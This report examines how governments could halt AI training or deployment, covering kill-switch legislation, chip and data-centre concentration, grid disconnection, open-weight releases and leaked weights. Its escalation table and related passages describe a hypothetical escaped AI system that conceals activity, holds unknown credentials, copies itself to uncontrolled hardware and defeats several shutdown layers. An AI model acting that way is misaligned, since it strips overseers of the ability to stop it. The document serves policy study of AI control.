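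A minister could use the power if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would not have to wait for deaths or a set amount of damage. Unlike the American bill, the amendment would cover people who used AI for an attack as well as systems acting on their own. Operators of data centres used for AI would have to install shutdown equipment and a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises, much as American air-defence authorities practised clearing the sky in Sky Shield. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, and the High Court could award compensation or cancel the measures used to enforce compliance.

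Sobel's amendment has no revenue threshold, so it could apply to a small company that runs a downloaded model in a British data centre, if many people in Britain or an essential service used the model. It could also stop other copies in British data centres, even if the firm that published the weights was abroad. But the amendment, like the American bill, would usually not cover a model used only within the company that developed it, because under the amendment the emergency has to involve a system available to the public or to essential services.

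MPs debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after Anthropic switched off its models in Britain and everywhere else. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the American decision as a warning about depending on foreign suppliers. The Commons passed the bill without Sobel's amendment. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

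The government rejected the idea, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or if someone abroad developed another. This substitution argument is strong for a model that runs in an American data centre, which would keep running even if a British minister closed every data centre in London. It is weaker for an AI system that is attacking British hospitals from a British data centre, where a local shutdown might at least interrupt the attack.

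On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The details would come later, in regulations and a consultation with industry.

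## Halting AI through data centres, power and chips

Sobel's amendment partly targeted data centres, which are attractive for a halt because a few companies own most of the AI chips in them. If those companies cooperated, they could stop most frontier training almost at once. A government would find it much harder to stop an uncooperative company by cutting off its electricity, or to find every data centre where a finished model might be running.

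### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and chips from Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* by the research group Epoch AI. All three companies outsource manufacturing, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of their chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

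Chip manufacturing is probably the most concentrated stage, but stopping it would have no immediate effect, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. Computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a year without new chips would hold capacity at its current level, about 30 per cent of what it would otherwise have reached.

The owners of existing chips matter more for a quick halt. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

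The largest sites are easy to identify. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November:

| Site | Power capacity for computing |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 megawatts |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | 824 megawatts |

San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of these three is uncertain. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

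Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the group was tracking 86 sites in September, with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. Two months earlier, it had listed just over 60 sites with about 27 per cent, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Nobody could have built that much in two months, so most of the increase probably came from finding more sites or from changes in method. The database still left out more than half of the world's AI compute.

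The American government has authority over most AI hardware, by a reasonable estimate 70 to 80 per cent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters on American soil as of May 2025. American companies own a similar share, since the five large companies are all American and smaller American firms own more. The two measures don't cover exactly the same chips, because American companies also build data centres abroad. The government could order those companies to halt their foreign sites too, though the host governments might object.

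China has about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Its share of computation is probably lower, because Huawei's Ascend 910B chip needs about 1.6 times as much power as an Nvidia H100 for the same computation, based on the specifications in Epoch AI's sales data.

### How many companies would have to comply

A halt to frontier training could be enforced through the developers or through the companies that own the hardware those developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of a single H100 chip).

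| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The total is about 6.1 million. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for 74 per cent of it, so these three developers would have to comply to stop most of this activity. Among the owners, Google, Amazon and Meta supplied just over 60 per cent, so those three could stop most frontier training outside China. Together with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, they could stop almost all of it.

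This count is rough because the estimates have wide ranges and include compute used for inference as well as training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If the others did much the same, the number of owners stays the same for training alone. The list also omits Chinese developers. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Even if all seven American owners complied fully, the large group of Chinese developers would therefore still be at work.

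Some developers depend heavily on one or two sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about two-fifths of the compute Anthropic was using. SpaceXAI had about nine-tenths of its compute at two sites in Memphis. Rivals also rent from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, so an order to SpaceX would now affect Anthropic as well.

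The five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. On Epoch AI's main assumption, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, so their share was about 38 per cent. The rest ran systems such as advertising, smaller developers' models and open-weight models. If the government ordered only the five developers to stop, cloud companies could rent the freed chips to someone else. To prevent this, an order would also have to require the chips' owners to leave them idle or check what new customers did with them.

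If the owners complied, a developer could not easily find other chips to rent at first. Compute was already scarce in 2026, and the hourly price of renting an accelerator had risen by about 30 per cent by May. But renting out chips is a large part of the owners' business, so an open-ended halt would give them a growing reason to ask for exemptions.

### Why training is easier to stop than inference

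Training a frontier model uses a large cluster of accelerators for weeks or months. Epoch AI finds the data centres that house these clusters using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Owners usually cannot hide these buildings, and an interruption at any point in a training run delays the model.

Serving a finished model takes far less compute than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. Epoch AI's database generally starts at sites of about 100 megawatts, and the group says smaller ones are harder to find. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including the equipment around it, so a 100-megawatt site could power around 70,000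 of them and a 10-megawatt site around 7,000. A site with 7,000 H100s would be poor for training a frontier model but could easily serve such a model to many users.

Halting inference would also hurt more people than halting training. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and most of them would notice within minutes if its models stopped answering, but might not notice for months if it stopped training the next model. This makes a training halt easier to sustain politically.

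A data centre can train one model while it serves another, so officials cannot tell from its size or location what it is doing. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training of models it released. Barnett and colleagues also distinguish post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further to improve or change its behaviour. A rule against large training runs could allow both experiments and post-training to continue.

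### Six steps from monitoring to a power cut

In a paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues consider what American authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. They list the responses in order of escalation, with a power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who must act | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
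| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company deploying it | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
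| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, operator of a shared data centre | Many private parties must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

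Companies can take the first four steps themselves. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an example of the third step. A developer can act quickly at this stage. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

That is fast, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. If staff took an hour to notice a problem and agree on what to do, the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total delay.

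Colgan and colleagues give an example in which the third step is unavailable from the start. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which modifies it and runs it in rented space in a shared data centre. The contract restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control. To preserve a control point, a developer must therefore keep the weights unpublished and also control the machines that run them.

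At the fourth step, a willing operator can turn off the servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so no single switch turns them off. If a system uses several data centres, every operator has to act. The fifth step involves still more parties. In 2001, every airliner depended on a single air traffic system, but a data centre can connect through several internet carriers, and no American agency has comparable day-to-day control over them.

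The first five steps could fail because the developer refuses to act, because it has lost control, because someone or something has compromised its systems, or because the people responsible cannot agree in time. Colgan and colleagues stress that a hostile AI system might cause several of these failures, so five layers of defence may offer much less protection than they seem to. With an invented one-in-ten chance of failure for each step, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 cases if the failures were independent, but perhaps as often as once in ten if a single cause could defeat every step.

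### What happens when the grid connection goes

Colgan and colleagues find that in a moderate emergency, neither federal nor state authorities in the US could lawfully disconnect a data centre fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity law does not provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site, or account for the possibility that a computer in one state might suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which could take too long.

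The other obstacle is backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on power generated on site. They conclude that cutting off grid power is at best a weak backstop.

Governments do have some power over the electricity that data centres use, but they created it to prevent blackouts.

The Texas legislature passed a disconnection law, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. It applies mainly to new customers that need at least 75 megawatts. Sites connected after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid cut their supply during a shortage that requires blackouts. In a less severe shortage, the state's grid operator can tell large customers to reduce demand or switch to their own generators. Texas does not appear to have used the law to cut off a data centre. These powers apply only during an electricity shortage, so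 the state could not lawfully use them just because an AI model was dangerous.

During a severe winter storm in January 2026, the federal Department of Energy used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency. The department authorised grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic region, and the utility Duke Energy in the Carolinas, to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites as a last resort before blackouts. The orders show that the federal government can intervene in a data centre's power supply within days, but their purpose was to increase electricity generation. Section 202(c) does not clearly allow the government to cut off a customer's electricity.

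A data centre can free grid power for other customers either by shutting down or by switching to its own generators. Only shutting down helps an AI halt, because accelerators do the same calculations on generator power as on grid power.

Some sites barely need the grid. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion of SpaceX's site. To shut down such a site, officials would have to cut off the gas as well. Blocking fuel deliveries would eventually stop diesel generators, but this may take days. The operator can switch off the generators at any time, but if it were willing to do that, officials would not need to cut the power.

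Legal obstacles might matter less in an extreme emergency. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials could quickly disregard them if civilisation were at stake, and Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 despite doubtful legal authority. The physical obstacles would remain. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly move elsewhere. If a system can restart on other machines faster than people can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

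They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. This is fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no plan for stopping a model if the company cannot or will not do it. It is less fair to Sobel's amendment, which provides for shutdown equipment and exercises, although the amendment is outside the paper's American scope. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes physical controls, operated by people, for rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure. These controls would help only if they also covered on-site generators.

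### What a planned halt would require

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction and wants governments to be able to stop its development. In the companion report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the technology, laws and institutions needed to do this an "Off Switch", and want governments to build it before anyone agrees to use it. The halt they favour would be global and could last for decades, much longer than any emergency halt of an industry.

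In their paper on technical requirements, Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures and rate how ready the technology for each one is. They rate 15 as high, meaning that no technological hurdle remains, 12 as medium and eight as low. The following are among the most relevant:

| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically to check which chips they have | High |
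| Monitor or restrict chips at the level of the data centre | High |
| Close chip factories in a way other countries can verify | High |
| Concentrate AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Build chips that can prove where they are | Low |
| Build usage limits into the chips themselves | Low |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |

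The ratings ignore whether anyone has the authority or willingness to act, so a high rating can mislead. Inspectors can count chips with today's technology, but they still need a law that lets them into the building, and in another country they need a treaty. The table is still encouraging for a halt aimed at large data centres, because most of the low ratings are for measures that would matter if chips had gone missing or if models could run on ordinary computers.

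Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for a halt, two of them their own. One is a moratorium on making new AI chips. It would be comparatively easy to verify, since only a few dozen advanced factories matter and they are large, expensive and fragile. A country could also try to impose it without its rivals' consent. Barnett and colleagues think a sufficiently early moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades. But the stock of chips has grown a great deal since they wrote in 2025. If the existing chips are enough to train or run a dangerous system, a moratorium on new ones comes too late, and governments have to control the existing chips as well.

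Their other plan, the "Last-minute Wake-up", is for governments that act only after AI has caused substantial harm. It starts with an emergency shutdown, followed by a worldwide system for monitoring compute. This system would mainly limit training but might also have to restrict post-training, inference and research into better algorithms. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave personal computers alone but say this might not be possible if capable models had already spread.

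Of the other three plans, *A Narrow Path* would combine a treaty against superintelligence with licences for large uses of compute. *Keep the Future Human* would rely on limits built into hardware and on greater legal liability. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, countries would deter one another from dangerous projects by threatening sabotage. All five plans require substantial control over compute, so they all depend on knowing where the chips are.

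An appendix covers emergency shutdown, for instance of a data centre running an AI system that nobody controls or one that criminals are using for a large cyberattack. It proposes four kinds of measure:

- **Finding the system.** Authorities would trace it to physical machines, for example through an internet address. Barnett and colleagues warn that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible.
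- **Slowing its spread.** Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real, identifiable people. Security testers could look for weaknesses in important software beforehand.
- **Last resorts.** Besides shutting down parts of the grid, the appendix suggests research into cyber weapons and into weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse.
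- **Limiting the damage.** Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have circuit breakers, safeguards that stop a failure in one part from spreading through the rest.

The last-resort measures would be far worse than any halt discussed so far. An electromagnetic pulse, for example, would affect nearby hospitals as well as data centres. The identity checks and circuit breakers look much more useful, because they would also help against ordinary fraud and accidents, and governments could introduce them before an emergency. They would reduce the harm an AI system could do even if nobody managed to switch it off.

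### Smuggled chips and data centres abroad

To enforce a long halt, officials need to know where the AI chips are. A manufacturer knows its first customer, but the chips may pass through server makers and resellers before they reach a data centre. American export controls have already created a market for smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure.

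Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, which implies about 7 million at the end of 2024. The 140,000 smuggled chips made up about 2 per cent of that earlier total, if each was about as powerful as an H100. That is a small share to escape a worldwide halt, but it is more chips than any single site had in the autumn of 2024. Whether they pose a threat depends partly on whether one developer can gather enough of them. The current share is uncertain because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its totals for China.

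Chips that can prove their location would help, and their low rating from 2025 is becoming outdated. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that can estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. But installation would be optional, and smugglers would have a strong reason to refuse it. A compulsory version would still miss the millions of older chips already in use unless their owners updated them.

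Legal data centres abroad are a larger gap in enforcement than smuggled chips, though not an immediate one. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. China had three of the 60 or so largest sites in July 2026. Its Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A developer that lost its American data centres would therefore struggle to find enough spare capacity elsewhere.

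Moving the hardware would also be slow. Bitcoin miners needed months to find new sites for their machines, and AI developers need buildings with much better cooling and networks. The largest AI data centres take somewhat less than two years to go from empty land to operation, so a halt of a few weeks would end before anyone finished building a replacement.

A halt of several years, however, could push investment in data centres abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of what makes a country attractive for AI data centres, and found that speed matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India in their ranking. They modelled delays from slow permits and grid connections, but a halt would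 have a similar effect on investors. The American government could try to stop American companies from building abroad, but foreign companies would still see an opportunity to build there.

### Better algorithms and scattered training

Even a government that controlled every large data centre would become somewhat less able to restrict AI training over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months.

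At the middle rate, the requirement falls by a factor of eight in two years (2^(24/8) = 8) and 64 in four. If a $100 million training run uses 20,000 accelerators for 104 days, the same result would take about 2,500 accelerators two years later and about 310 after four years. At 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, the site would shrink from 28 megawatts to 3.5 and then to less than half a megawatt. A halt based on a fixed limit on computation would therefore permit increasingly capable models unless officials kept lowering the limit, and they would eventually be looking for sites no larger than an ordinary office building.

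Better algorithms would also make a leak more serious. After two years of progress at this rate, 140,000 smuggled chips could do the work of about 1.1 million today, close to what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that one developer has all the smuggled chips and that research continues at full speed. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a halt would probably slow them down. Barnett and colleagues would also prohibit some algorithmic research. That looks harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a researcher can work out a new method on a whiteboard.

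Spreading training over many sites hardly weakens a halt when one company controls them all, because that company can obey a single order. Large companies already link some of their own data centres. Microsoft, for example, designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work together.

A run with many independent owners would be harder to stop, because officials would have to find each of them. Such runs exist, but they are small by frontier standards. In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that independent participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. It was among the largest projects of this kind. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

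6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 330,000 hours to do this many operations, less than 1 per cent of the 50 million accelerator-hours in the $100 million example. The chips at New Carlisle at the end of 2025 could have done them in about 40 minutes.

The gap may narrow, since Covenant-72B took roughly eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, a late-2024 model trained over the internet. But frontier training runs are growing too. Frontier developers can afford whichever training method works best, and they have kept building larger single sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. As long as that continues, halting only the largest sites would still stop the most ambitious training.

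## Open-weight models and leaked copies

A halt on training would leave finished models in use. Officials can stop the use of a finished model with a single order only while its developer alone holds the weights. Once the developer publishes them, thousands of people can have copies within days.

### What happens when a company publishes weights

A developer usually uploads the file containing an open-weight model's weights to a model-sharing website such as Hugging Face or China's ModelScope. Cloud companies download it and sell access to the model, while other firms run it on their own servers. Volunteers compress it to fit smaller machines, or train it further for a particular job, and post the results as new models. A copy can run without an internet connection or the developer's servers. The licence may forbid some uses, but the file works just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

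A developer can no longer halt all use of a model once it releases the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, planned to release the weights by 4 November. It released them that day. Before the release, an order from Beijing to Moonshot could have stopped all use of the model, but afterward it could stop only Moonshot's own service.

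A developer can still change a model before releasing its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that use software flaws. According to The Next Web, this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so people could still download a model much better at hacking than the last one. Someone with the weights could also try to train the lost ability back in.

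The American government's plan for testing new models largely omits tests of open-weight models before publication. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a voluntary testing framework that exempted open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government wanted to test only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open-weight models might face tests later if they improved sharply. Starting with closed models made sense because they were more capable, but testing an open-weight model is useful for a halt only if it happens before publication.

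### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. Another person proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, with the stated aim of saving the company bandwidth.

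Meta kept screening applicants and sent takedown requests to websites. GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the weights after Meta complained of copyright infringement, and some people who had posted versions on Hugging Face hid them. But the torrent let users copy the files from one another, so these removals could not end the copying. Meta's legal position was also uncertain because copyright may not protect numbers that a computer has calculated.

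By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced that they had spent less than $600 training the same model to follow instructions. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and most companies to use commercially.

The takedowns probably deterred businesses more than hobbyists, because a company that built a product on the leaked weights risked a lawsuit from Meta, while an anonymous user at home risked very little. Llama 2 then gave companies a legal alternative, so nobody can tell how long the deterrent would have lasted.

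### How far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available hosted model scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points, and the leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

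A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out. The result also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 at its launch on another index from the same firm, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Other measurements suggest longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports results for general ability and hacking separately. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private questions.

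| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have not released, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer than they show.

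The lag between hosted and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a halt on hosted models alone could keep an ability from the public. Fable 5 had been out for 148 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher overall score. The comparison is less reliable for hacking, because Moonshot had deliberately weakened that ability in Kimi.

Another Chinese company, Zhipu, came closer. According to a joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's developer had considered that model too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

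The lag might grow if hosted models were halted. The two committees' chairmen accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models through fraudulent accounts. If such distillation explains much of these developers' progress, halting American hosted models would slow them too.

### How many copies exist

Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads by August 2026. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives this as a six-month total, while *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026) describes it as cumulative across all platforms. The cumulative reading is more plausible because Hugging Face had counted about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads that year. Google's models had 418 million and Meta's 227 million. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads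 by August 2025.

These figures do not count copies in use. An automated system may download the same file each time it starts, while a company may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. Most downloads are of small models. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises a Hugging Face report, attributes 83 per cent of downloads where the model's size is known to models with fewer than a billion parameters, and 1 per cent to those with more than 100 billion.

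Large models can still spread quickly. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 4 September, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads within weeks. If only one download in a hundred produced a separate, lasting copy, about 4,100 people or organisations would have the model. Even if each were independently 99 per cent likely to obey an order to delete it, the chance that all would obey would be roughly one in a billion billion.

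Altered versions of a model are harder to find. A compressed or retrained version is a different file, so a website that searches only for exact copies of the original will miss it. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day.

### The hardware for one copy

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights need to fit in the memory of the accelerators. Developers usually train with 16 bits for each parameter, but people who run a model can round each number to 4 bits, with some loss of quality. For a model with a trillion parameters:

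1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 gigabytes

An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640. The model fits, leaving 140 gigabytes for the conversations it is processing. Amazon Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, would need 550 gigabytes, so it would just fit too.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it has 3 trillion parameters, probably a rounded figure, since Maier puts the model it is built on at 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. That would fill most of the memory of three H100 servers, or fit in one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have up to 288 gigabytes each.

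Training a model takes far more hardware than running a finished one. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 4 million hours to do this. A cluster of 2,000 could finish in 83 days, but the eight-chip server that can run the model would take 57 years.

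Only a few companies can afford such training and the failed experiments that precede it, but many more organisations could run the resulting model. At $2 per accelerator-hour, renting an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, which a university department, a medium-sized business or a well-funded criminal group could afford. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest held AI compute equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s, enough in principle for some 580,000 such servers. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 could run 17,500 copies at eight chips each.

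A single server is also hard to find by its electricity use. It needs about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home car chargers, so the method Chinese officials used to find large bitcoin mines would not pick out one AI server in an office.

### What a home computer can run

Smaller models can run without a server. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 includes a 35-billion-parameter model that takes up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI scores the model's hosted version, released in February 2026, at 144.9 for general ability, and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, at 144.7. Both scores are uncertain by several points, and rounding to 4 bits may lower the Qwen model's score. Still, the gap of under seven months between the two models fits Epoch AI's 2025 finding that models on consumer hardware match the frontier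 within a year.

Small open-weight models can write and correct programs, summarise private documents and answer questions offline. They usually know fewer facts than large models and make more mistakes on long jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor 23 points below the top hosted model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a server ten points below. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone with no signal.

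If only the largest models have a dangerous ability, home computers matter little for a halt at first, but they might matter a great deal a year later if smaller models have gained the ability by then. Stopping the training of new models would slow this spread, because somebody has to train each better small model before anyone can download it.

### Control points after release

| Control point | Users it could reach | Users it would miss |
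|---|---|---|
| Download sites | People who do not yet have the file, and systems that download it again each time they start | Existing holders, and people who use torrents or foreign sites |
| Cloud hosts | Customers who use the model through the host or rent its accelerators | Owners of suitable hardware, and customers of foreign hosts |
| Accelerator sellers | Organisations that need new hardware | Anyone who already has enough |
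| Payment companies | Businesses that sell access to the model | People who use it privately, or inside a company |
| Legal liability | Companies with assets and customers in the country | Anonymous users, criminals and foreign governments |

Download sites could stop most new downloads from their own pages by removing a small share of those pages. According to Wallstreetcn, Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model pages after July 2026, and 1.5 per cent of them, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. The site could remove those pages quickly. It would have to do so itself, since Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. People who already had the files could still repost them elsewhere, including on ModelScope, which an American order would not bind.

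Cloud hosts can stop some of the current use of open-weight models. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, were open-weight. A host that offers a model by name can withdraw it within minutes. But if a customer rents accelerators and loads a renamed copy, the host may see only that the machines are busy.

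Payment companies have even less leverage over the use of open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Blocking payments to Alibaba would therefore not have interrupted Airbnb's use of Qwen. Payment companies could still hurt a business that sells access to a banned model.

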